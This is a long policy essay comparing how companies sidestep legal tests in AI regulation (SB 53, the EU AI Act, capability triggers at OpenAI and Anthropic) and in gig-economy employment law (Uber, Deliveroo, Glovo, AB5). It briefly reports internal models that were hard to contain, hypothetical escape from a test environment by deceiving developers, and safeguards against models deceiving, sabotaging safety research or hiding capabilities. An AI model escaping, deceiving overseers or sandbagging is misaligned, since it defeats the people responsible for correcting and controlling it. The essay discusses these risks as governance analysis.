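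Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, calling it "experimental". The model immediately topped a popular leaderboard, and within days Google had opened it to free users. When TechCrunch asked why there was no model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Google began charging software developers for a preview version in early April and published a short card in mid-April. Outside experts said the card had too little detail to judge the model's risks. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety pledge it had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul, and Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments.

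SB 53 now mostly rules out both explanations. A developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a frontier model, and whether a model is frontier depends on its training compute, not on what the company calls it or how it compares with the company's other models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's training compute. If it was below 10^26 FLOP, OpenAI could release the same model today without a report, but it would have to justify that by the compute figure.

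An "experimental" public release would now be hard to exclude from the definition of deployment. Google could say the release was mainly to evaluate the model, but a court could ask whether users were paying and whether they were testing the model or just using it. In the EU, a company puts a model on the market by supplying it commercially, "whether in return for payment or free of charge", so a free trial counts. Neither of the 2025 models has had to meet the EU's rules yet, because the AI Act gives companies until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

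### Models that stay inside the company

A developer that keeps a model internal does not need to argue about the word "deploy". Whether to do so became an open debate in late 2026. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

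This would not be arbitrage under the counterfactual test, because the employees' reasons have nothing to do with disclosure laws. But the legal effect would be the same. Without deployment, the developer publishes no transparency report, and the public learns much less about the model.

California requires a large developer's framework to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and to provide for a review before the company uses a model "extensively" inside the business. The summaries of internal risk that the developer sends the state are confidential because late amendments took them out of the public reports, according to a California Legislature analysis. The same amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, which matters because only insiders can see an unreleased model.

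The summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, but in New York and Illinois the regulator must agree to any other schedule. All three states also require reports of critical safety incidents involving internal models, but the bar is high. In California, a model's escape from a test environment that hurt nobody would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

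Location matters more for an internal model than for a released one. New York's act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A public chatbot has users in New York wherever its developer is based. An internal model may be outside the act if only staff in San Francisco use it, but not if employees in a New York office use it too.

The EU's gap is wider. Its duties for general-purpose models mostly depend on placing a model on the market, and a recital (an explanatory passage) in the AI Act says they should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes. This exemption requires that the processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and that the use does not affect the rights of people in the EU. A company whose internal model writes much of the code for its commercial products would struggle to meet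 the first condition. The Commission could argue this, but it would first have to learn that the model exists. The duty to notify the Commission might not ensure that it does, because a developer that never intends to sell the model may say the duty does not apply.

### Looking past the label

Elite Taxi and Airbnb Ireland suggest how to write these definitions. In Elite Taxi, Uber's description of itself failed because the judges asked who set the fare and who chose the drivers. The strongest terms in AI law work similarly. A company cannot stop being an affiliate by renaming itself, and two companies cannot avoid New York's definition by dividing up a training run they planned together. "Substantially modified" is weak because the developer writes the test. "Deploy" is also weak, since it depends on whether a third party has access, and a model used only inside the company can still do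 a great deal of work and possibly harm.

Legislators could extend the approach by placing duties on whoever can decide how a model is trained, who may use it and when to withdraw it. A company that bought a model's weights would then take on the duties too, and a company running a powerful model internally would have them from the day it began to rely on it. But California wants developers to be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, and a test that weighs several facts about control is harder to apply in advance than a FLOP count. Legislators can reduce the problem by using compute or spending to decide which models the law covers and control to decide who is responsible for them.

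Control is a poor test for assigning legal duties once a company has really given it up. Airbnb won its case partly because hosts set their own rents, but its bookings still affected the housing supply. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, supervise their users or prevent further training. If duties lasted only as long as control, open release would end them, so for these models the law has to attach duties to the decision to publish, when the developer last has control.

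## Who counts as an employee

Control also decides most disputes about employment. No numerical threshold separates an employee from an independent contractor, so a judge has to weigh the facts of each relationship. A platform company creates nearly all of those facts because it writes the contract and designs the app that assigns jobs, sets pay and logs what happened, so it can change the evidence before anyone sues. An AI developer is in a similar position when a law depends on what its model can do and the developer runs the tests.

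Platforms have good financial reason to dispute who counts as an employee. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage. The European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers in the EU is misclassified, and that this costs public budgets up to €4 billion a year in taxes and contributions.

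### Uber and Deliveroo in the UK Supreme Court

British law has a middle category, the "worker", who has a right to the minimum wage and paid leave but not to an employee's full protection against dismissal. Two Uber drivers in London, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, persuaded an employment tribunal in 2016 that they were workers. Uber appealed three times and lost each time.

Uber's case rested on its standard contracts, which described Uber as a technology provider and booking agent, and the ride as a contract between driver and passenger. On this account, Uber collected the fare on the driver's behalf and kept 20 per cent as a service fee. Uber also stressed that drivers chose when and how much they worked.

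In *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected Uber's reliance on its written agreement with drivers. It held that a court should not even start from the written agreement, because employment law exists to protect people who have little say over their terms, and employers could otherwise avoid it through the wording of their contracts. The judges looked instead at what Uber did. Uber set the maximum fare and imposed the contract terms, logged drivers off for ten minutes if they declined too many trips, dismissed those whose ratings stayed too low, and prevented drivers from building up their own customers. In practice, a driver could earn more only by working longer.

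Two years later, Deliveroo won a case in the same court about its food couriers in north London. The UK Supreme Court's *Independent Workers Union of Great Britain v Central Arbitration Committee and another* (2023) relies on findings by the committee, a public body that rules on union recognition.

| Question | Uber's drivers | Deliveroo's riders |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone else do the job? | No, each driver needed a personal licence | Yes, almost anyone, and Deliveroo did not police it |
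| What happened if they refused work? | Uber logged them off for ten minutes | Deliveroo did not end contracts over it |
| Could they work for rivals? | In theory | Yes, even at the same time |

Deliveroo riders' right to send a substitute decided the case. In British law, a worker must undertake to do the work personally, and a rider who may send anyone else has not done so. Birketts' *Employment status of Deliveroo drivers* describes the "almost unfettered" right as fatal to the union's argument. Deliveroo had put the clause into a new contract only weeks before the committee's 2017 hearing, which looks as if it was done to suit the case, but the committee found that riders really could use substitutes without criticism or sanction. The court that had looked beyond Uber's contracts also looked beyond Deliveroo's, and found that the practice matched the contract.

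So the two rulings are more consistent than they appear. Deliveroo also set its riders' fees, so control over price was not enough by itself to make them workers. The companies differed in the cost of giving up control, K in the earlier inequality. Deliveroo could let riders send substitutes at little cost because diners hardly mind who delivers their food. Uber could not let drivers do the same because the licensing rules forbade it and passengers wanted to know who was picking them up.

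The Deliveroo ruling is limited because the union wanted recognition for collective bargaining, not back pay, and only its human rights argument was left by the time the case reached the Supreme Court. Letting riders use substitutes has also become harder for the company. Riders could rent their accounts to people with no right to work in Britain, so under government pressure in 2024 Deliveroo began requiring them to register substitutes. Each check gives Deliveroo back a little of the control it had given up, and a future tribunal could take that into account.

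Uber's defeat was also incomplete. According to Stevens & Bolton's *Landmark ruling for gig economy*, Uber first responded that the ruling concerned "a small group of drivers using the Uber app in 2016" and that its business had since changed. A month later it gave more than 70,000 British drivers the minimum wage, holiday pay and a pension. But it counted their working time only from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger, although the judges had upheld a finding that drivers were working whenever they were logged in, within their licensed area and ready to accept trips. This excluded the waiting time that New York's formula was meant to cover.

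### Reversing the burden of proof

Aslam and Farrar had to prove their case against a company that held most of the evidence. A presumption of employment instead requires the company to prove that a person is self-employed.

California's version is called the ABC test. The state's Supreme Court adopted it in 2018 in a case against Dynamex, a courier company that had converted its employed drivers into contractors in 2004. Under the older test a judge weighed about a dozen factors, none of them decisive. Under the new one, everybody who works for a business counts as its employee unless the business proves all of the following:

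- (A) it does not control or direct how the person does the work, either under the contract or in fact;
- (B) the work is outside the usual course of its business;
- (C) the person customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

Assembly Bill 5 (AB5), in force since January 2020, wrote the test into statute and extended it to more areas of employment law. Part B is the hardest part for platforms to get around. A platform can loosen its app's control over workers until part A is arguable, but it still sells rides however it changes the app. Similarly, a plumbing company mostly can't hire a plumber as a contractor, though a shop can. Part B alone would also make employees of many ordinary freelancers, so the legislature exempted a long list of occupations, including doctors, lawyers and estate agents, and added more in September 2020.

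Spain and the EU chose presumptions that still depend on control.

| Law | What triggers the presumption | How redesigning the work could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB5 (2020) | Any work done for a business | Hardly at all, because of part B |
| Spain, "rider law" (2021) | Delivery of goods, where a company organises and directs the work, including through an algorithm | By giving up control, or by moving riders to a subcontractor |
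| EU Platform Work Directive (2024) | Facts showing direction and control, as each country's law defines them | The same, with differences from country to country |

The Spanish law followed a September 2020 Supreme Court ruling that a rider for Glovo, a Barcelona delivery company, was an employee. The law's most useful clause counts direction by an algorithm as management, so a company that directs its riders through software can no longer say that nobody gives them orders.

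The Directive obliges the 27 member states to write into national law a presumption that people are employees when the facts show that a platform controls their work. The platform must then prove that the person is self-employed. *Zero for 27* (2026), on the blog Thoughts of European, notes that no government voted against the Directive in October 2024 and only Germany abstained. The Commission had first proposed a fixed list of indicators, any two of which would have been enough to trigger the presumption. The governments dropped the list during negotiations, so a worker must now establish control under national law before the burden shifts. That is easier than proving the whole case, but the worker still has to gather evidence that the platform holds. Other parts of the Directive may help, since they require platforms to explain how their automated systems judge people's work.

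### How the companies responded

Some companies responded by leaving the market. Deliveroo pulled out of Spain in November 2021, three months after the rider law took effect, and about 3,900 people lost their work. The company had already said that Spain brought in less than 2 per cent of its sales and that staying would take too much investment, so the law probably hastened an exit from a market where Deliveroo was weak. In California, AB5 reached far beyond the platforms it was aimed at. Vox Media ended its contracts with about 200 freelance writers weeks before the law took effect.

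Other platforms put a subcontractor between themselves and the riders. Uber Eats did so in Spain in 2021, then went back to self-employed riders in 2022, complaining that it could not compete with Glovo while Glovo still used them. Subcontracting can satisfy the letter of a presumption of employment, since every rider has an employer, while the app goes on directing the work. That employer may be a small firm with few assets to pay a claim. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) examines the practice in German food delivery and supports requiring platforms to employ their riders directly, as does the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments. Germany has required large slaughterhouses to employ their meat cutters directly since 2021. The Directive does not ban subcontracting, but it requires governments to give people who work through intermediaries the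 same protection as those who contract with the platform directly.

Redesigning the app is closest to arbitrage in the strict sense, and California provides unusually good evidence of motive. As AB5 took effect, Uber began showing Californian drivers the destination before they accepted a trip, let them decline without penalty and allowed some to set their own fares. In November 2020 voters passed Proposition 22, which exempted app-based drivers from AB5. Over the following year Uber withdrew the fare-setting feature and restricted the information about destinations. Under the counterfactual test, this reversal strongly suggests that Uber made the changes because of AB5.

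Uber also declined to comply. Its chief lawyer argued in 2019 that driving was outside the usual course of Uber's business, which was running a technology platform. A San Francisco judge rejected that argument in August 2020 and ordered Uber and Lyft to reclassify their drivers. The companies threatened to shut down in California, an appeal court suspended the order, and voters passed Proposition 22 before the companies had to comply.

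### Glovo

Glovo defied a presumption of employment for longer, and at greater cost, than any other platform. After the Supreme Court ruling and the rider law, it hired some couriers for its grocery business and kept the rest self-employed. It changed its app so that the self-employed couriers no longer had to book shifts and had some say over their rates. When labour inspectors asked whether it had recognised its riders as employees, Glovo replied that the relationship the courts had ruled on no longer existed. According to Libre Mercado's *El jefe de Glovo, a un paso de ser juzgado* (2026), the judge who later investigated its chief executive called it an "unquestionable reality" that riders had gone on working in the same conditions.

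A labour court in San Sebastián ruled on Glovo's earlier system in January 2025. The company argued that riders chose their own hours and could reject orders without penalty. According to Eurofound, the EU agency that researches working conditions, the court found that Glovo organised, directed and controlled 168 couriers through the app.

The sanctions began in 2022, when the labour ministry fined Glovo nearly €79 million. According to AP, the minister, Yolanda Díaz, told reporters that the fine had led Glovo to hire the 10,000 riders concerned, which is hard to reconcile with the judge's account. Four months later, inspectors in Madrid imposed almost €57 million more. International Employment Lawyer breaks this down into €32.9 million for breaches of labour law, €19 million in unpaid contributions and €5.2 million because some couriers had no work permit.

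These large sums look smaller beside the cost of complying. In 2025 Glovo planned to spend €100 million to regularize the status of 15,000 riders, according to WageIndicator's *Glovo CEO Oscar Pierre Admits Early Missteps in Worker Contracts* (2025).

| Item | Amount | Riders | Per rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine, 2022 | €79 million | 10,000 | €7,900 |
| Madrid sanctions, 2023 | €56.7 million | 7,800 | €7,300 |
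| Unpaid contributions in San Sebastián, October 2018 to December 2020 | €0.41 million | 168 | €2,400 |
| Planned cost of regularising riders, 2025 | €100 million | 15,000 | €6,700 |

The 2022 fine equaled the cost of about 14 months of compliance. From the start of the rider law in August 2021 to the end of 2024, Glovo avoided perhaps €22,000 for each full-year rider position, nearly three times the fine per position. This rough estimate is probably low because Glovo made the switch during 2025, so the planned figure may not reflect a full year. Glovo also delayed payment by appealing.

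By 2025, Spain's social security system was seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines. Glovo's German owner, Delivery Hero, had to explain that the "going concern" wording in its accounts, a standard warning about whether a company can stay in business, did not mean it would leave Spain (Euro Weekly News' *Glovo reaffirms commitment to Spain* (2025)). However, ECIJA's *The National Court forces Glovo to pay contributions* reports that the court ordered Glovo to pay overdue contributions but no penalty, because the riders' status had been open to reasonable doubt until the 2020 ruling. About twenty lower-court rulings in Glovo's favour had helped create that doubt. A company that litigates every case can therefore lower its own penalty, at least until the highest court rules.

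Prosecutors meanwhile pursued Glovo's co-founder and chief executive, Óscar Pierre. At the end of 2022, Spain had amended its criminal code to allow prison terms of six months to six years for employers who impose illegal conditions by hiring people outside an employment contract, or who keep doing so after an official order to stop. A Barcelona judge summoned Pierre to testify on 3 December 2024. The day before he was due to testify, Glovo announced that it would employ its riders.

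Pierre still defended the old model in a 15-minute court appearance, described in The Olive Press' *Glovo boss appears in Spanish court* (2024), and presented the change as a way to secure "social peace". Delivery Hero also had commercial reasons to settle. But the fines had been in place for almost two years without producing the change, and a chief executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, so the criminal case probably determined at least when the change happened.

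Five labour inspectors from different parts of Spain testified in 2025 that Glovo had failed to comply with court rulings, which the defence denied (WageIndicator's *Labour Inspectors Accuse Glovo of Failing to Comply with Court Rulings* (2025)). In July 2026 Pierre's lawyers asked the judge to drop the case and accused the inspectorate of bias (Público's *El jefe de Glovo pide el archivo de la causa* (2026)). Pierre has not been convicted, but in September the judge closed the investigation and gave the parties ten days to file submissions, the last step before a trial.

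Glovo's rival Just Eat had employed its riders and signed an agreement with the unions in 2021. It sued Glovo for unfair competition, but a Barcelona court dismissed the claim in July 2025, according to Eurofound's *All initiatives*. Just Eat carried the extra cost of complying early in Spain for more than three years and has so far recovered none of it.

In February 2026, Italian prosecutors placed Glovo's subsidiary under judicial supervision, which lets a court oversee how a company is run, after finding that riders received an average of €2.50 per delivery (Eurofound, *Italian court places Foodinho under supervision amid worker classification dispute*, 2026).

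### Effects on jobs and pay

The best-known estimate of AB5's effects comes from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University. Its economists (2024) used monthly household survey data to compare California with other states before and after January 2020. In the occupations AB5 did not exempt, self-employment fell by 10.5 per cent and total employment by 4.4 per cent. Total employment would have stayed about the same if the law had only turned contractors into employees, so this suggests that many contractors lost work.

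The timing weakens this conclusion. The pandemic began two months after AB5 took effect, and California's restrictions were among the strictest in the country. Occupations with many contractors, such as performing and personal services, were also among the hardest hit by closures. A second Mercatus study doesn't depend on 2020, because it covers states that adopted ABC tests at various dates. It estimated that the tests cut self-employment by just over 6 per cent and ordinary employment by just under 5 per cent. The fall in ordinary employment is odd, because the tests put no new duty on a business for people it already employs. It may partly reflect other differences between the states.

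Neither study measures what AB5 did to ride-hailing, because Uber and Lyft never applied it. Their drivers stayed contractors throughout 2020.

In 2019, Keith Chen, Judith Chevalier, Peter Rossi and Emily Oehlsen, who worked at Uber, used the hours that Uber drivers chose to work to estimate how much the drivers valued being able to start and stop when they liked. They concluded that drivers gained more than twice as much from this arrangement as they would have from a less flexible one. Drivers stand to lose this benefit through reclassification only if employment brings fixed shifts. British drivers still chose their hours after 2021, when they were workers with a minimum wage, whereas Glovo planned for its Spanish riders to work in time slots.

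Higher pay per job does not guarantee higher earnings either. In 2024 Seattle set a minimum payment for each delivery without changing couriers' employment status. Using earnings data from a driver app, Yuan An, Andrew Garin and Brian Kovak (2025) found that base pay per delivery rose, but customers tipped less and the most active couriers completed fewer deliveries. Those couriers' monthly earnings did not change. The main apps also charged customers a fee of about $5 on orders in the city.

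For Spain we have job counts, which cannot show what would have happened without the law. Eurofound (2026) reports that Glovo proposed in March 2026 to dismiss up to 750 riders in 60 smaller cities, where it said uneven demand made salaried delivery hard to sustain. After talks with the unions, it agreed to 436 dismissals and kept operating in nine cities it had planned to leave. The dismissals came to about 2 per cent of the roughly 21,000 couriers then working with Glovo, some through subcontractors. The collapse the industry predicted has not happened, though some riders in smaller cities lost their jobs.

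### The Directive at its deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver (Haász 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten more had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the Directive. Simet and Bacciarelli, who wrote a day before the deadline and did not count Lithuania, found that eight governments, including those of Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

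Unions fear that some governments will use the directive's implementation to weaken their existing laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*). It can take governments that miss the deadline to the EU's Court of Justice, but the fines tend to be small relative to national budgets. The court ordered Spain to pay €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day (about €7 million a year) for its delay in implementing a directive on parental and carers' leave.

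The platforms have therefore gained time in 23 countries without doing anything, and the Directive lets them keep part of that advantage. For contracts that began before the deadline, the presumption of employment covers only the period after the deadline. Governments may also exclude the presumption from tax and social security proceedings, which in Spain produced the largest claim against Glovo.

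### What made the tests hold

Shifting the burden of proof saved time. Without a presumption, Aslam and Farrar waited more than four years after their tribunal victory for a final ruling, which covered only the facts of 2016. Within eight months of the ABC test law taking effect, a Californian judge ordered two whole companies to reclassify their drivers. Part B made that possible because he did not have to work out how much control the app exercised. But Glovo held out for more than three years under a presumption, so a favourable rule of evidence doesn't produce compliance by itself.

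Because courts look at actual practice, a company can't win with paperwork alone, but it can still do what Deliveroo did and actually give up control. The test worked if employment law exists to protect people whom a company controls. But if the law exists to make sure that people who deliver food for a living earn the minimum wage, the test left out a low-paid group that only a rule like part B would have covered.

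In Spain, the liabilities that grew over time seem to have mattered more than the fines. Unpaid contributions accumulated each month a company delayed, and the criminal offence punished continuing the practice after an official order. The longer a company resists, the smaller a one-off fine can become relative to its savings, and the fine deters even less if judges excuse the period when the law was unclear.

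The EU AI Act's compute presumption also puts the burden on the company, and the Act requires the Commission to consider how long a breach lasted when it sets a fine. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and does not specify a penalty per day. A large developer that published a transparency report a year late could argue that it had committed one violation and faced the same maximum penalty as if the report had been a day late.

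## Capability triggers

Uber and Deliveroo could redesign their apps to suit the legal test of employment, but legislatures and courts wrote that test. Some AI laws let companies write their own test. In California, a large developer defines what would make a model dangerous, tests its own models against that definition and decides whether they meet it.

A capability trigger is a rule that applies to a model of any size once somebody judges that it can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or do the work of AI researchers. Such a rule can reach a strong model trained with relatively little compute, such as the 2026 Claude models that took less than 10^26 FLOP.

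A capability trigger is much harder to apply than a compute threshold, because evaluators have to infer a dangerous ability from tests, whereas a developer's logs record FLOP. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one demanding method, in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and evaluators compare their success rates. If 20 per cent succeed alone and 35 per cent succeed with the model, somebody has to decide whether a 15-point difference is enough to call the model dangerous. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has pointed out that every rule based on capabilities relies on accurate evaluations.

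### Who writes the trigger

Most capability triggers are in the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. These frameworks were originally voluntary, but California's SB 53 made them partly binding by requiring large developers to publish one and follow it. The law does not specify how dangerous a model must be before safeguards apply, so a company that promises little can comply easily, while one that promises a lot and falls short risks a penalty. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for that penalty.

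The EU's version gives the company less discretion. When the European Commission designates a model below the compute threshold, it must consider criteria listed in an annex to the AI Act, including benchmark results and the number of business users. But the Commission still depends heavily on what the provider tells it.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets risk levels and matching safeguards. The rating meant OpenAI thought the model wrote code well enough to help someone cause serious damage, especially if they automated it or used it at scale.

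Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore the law. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, for models with high cybersecurity risk the framework requires special safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

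OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI had written that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It had no definitive way to measure this, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own experts, including an internal safety advisory group.

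OpenAI's reading makes some sense as safety policy. A model that cannot act alone for long has fewer chances to deceive or sabotage, so safeguards against such behaviour may matter less for it. But a trigger that requires a second condition is more likely to miss a dangerous model. If each condition's test detects a dangerous ability 80 per cent of the time, a trigger with one condition misses 20 per cent of dangerous models, and a trigger that requires two independent conditions misses 36 per cent. The miss rate rises further if one of the conditions has only a proxy test.

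Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the framework did not look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI was trying to avoid admitting it had not followed its plan. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since its previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

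That last point is the hardest for OpenAI to answer, because it wrote the framework and its safety report shows that it had noticed the problem by release day. SB 53 also makes it easy to amend a framework, since a developer only has to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

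Nolan also asked the Attorney General's office about the case. A representative said the department was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The counterfactual test gives no clear answer here. OpenAI would have wanted to release a strong coding model quickly with or without SB 53, so the law probably did not cause the decision, but it did change what OpenAI could safely say afterwards. When frameworks were voluntary, a company could admit that it had departed from its own policy and lose only some goodwill. Under SB 53 an admission is evidence of a violation, so a company has good reason to argue about the framework's wording instead. Arguing does a company almost no harm compared with delaying a product, and a vague framework leaves more room for it.

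### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a trigger for models that speed up AI research. If models help build stronger models, progress could become too fast for people to check. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also crosses it if AI speeds up improvement enough to fit two years of progress at the baseline rate into one year.

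*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the doubling test. Anthropic compares its current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it achieved before it had such help. Automation, as opposed to more staff or chips, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The test applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast is enough.

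When a capability trigger fires depends heavily on the quantity it measures. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A trigger based on staff productivity would have fired long before then. But overall progress speeds up by less than researchers do, because they still have to wait for experiments to run. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally. In that model, AI would have to make researchers roughly four to nine times faster to double the overall pace at first, and perhaps ten times faster to sustain it.

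In a risk report published on 14 August 2026 and covering February to July, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, although models scored too close to the maximum on its best task-based tests for the tests to tell them apart (ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026)). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two.

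METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the unredacted version. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that exceeding two overall seemed plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated that the private report's figures for one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and said "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was literally accurate, but it suggested a larger margin below the threshold than the private figures did.

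In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models that existed in mid-July was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR published a broader estimate the same day, 5 November. Its staff had worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speedup, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in training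 compute as the cause.

The published part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR's estimate of the acceleration depends on the analyst's choices.

| Analysis of AECI scores | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
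| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The threshold of two is inside the main interval, so this evidence alone leaves close to even odds on which side of it Anthropic was on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an earlier Anthropic system card put the figure at about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. An outsider who tracked only public releases could still argue that ability had jumped once and the underlying pace had not changed. Only Anthropic could supply the data that make that argument hard to sustain.

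Readers cannot check most of the rest. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

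Anthropic's reason is credible, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would be valuable to competitors, and if fast progress is dangerous, publishing the method could add to the danger. But Anthropic could give the same reason for redacting almost any evidence about this trigger, including evidence that embarrassed the company. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had no power to insist, and it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

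Anthropic quickly changed its public position. Five days after METR's assessment, it announced in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk report | Acceleration of less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Prospectus | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
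| 2 November | First amendment | It had missed one in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It has met the threshold, because of what it expects |

The last two rows are compatible, because the system card covers one model and the prospectus covers the company's pace. Anthropic based its determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and said it had not relied on observations of current models. It said forecasts were needed because much of the evidence comes from lagging indicators. A benchmark score shows a faster pace only after the research behind it is finished. The prospectus does not identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

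Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence, had concluded on 6 November that Anthropic was already over the threshold. By her reading the company acted late, but it still acted earlier than a rule based on observed results would have required. Few companies under a platform law volunteered that a threshold applied to them. The prediction that every company will argue that it falls below every threshold would have been wrong here.

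The admission had limited consequences for Anthropic, however. Meeting the threshold commits the company to recording critical AI-development activity, using AI to watch for misconduct by staff and AI systems, and doing further security and alignment research, among other measures. It does not oblige the company to stop training or releasing models. The policy recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own. The policy is also voluntary, and Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, so an error about this threshold would not necessarily break the law.

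The prospectus created its own incentives. American securities law makes a company liable to investors for material misstatements and omissions in a prospectus, and the sums at risk can far exceed SB 53's $1 million penalty. Fast progress also appeals to prospective investors. If the MONITOR Act attached a long approval process to the same trigger, B in the earlier inequality would be far larger, and keeping the words "or expect" would become expensive.

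### A limit on pretraining loss

Some of these difficulties would disappear if a single number could represent a model's abilities. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting text after the first stage of training. He published OpenAI's figures for models from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased one, as 机器之心 reported. Under his proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone.

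Loss has several advantages. Developers already use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and it has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks have saturated. It also reflected the recent change of pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line to OpenAI's figures and found that its measure of loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

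That change shortens the time a developer has to respond before reaching a limit. If OpenAI had set a limit 0.05 below its best model, it would have had more than two years to improve its monitoring at the old rate, but under four months at the new one.

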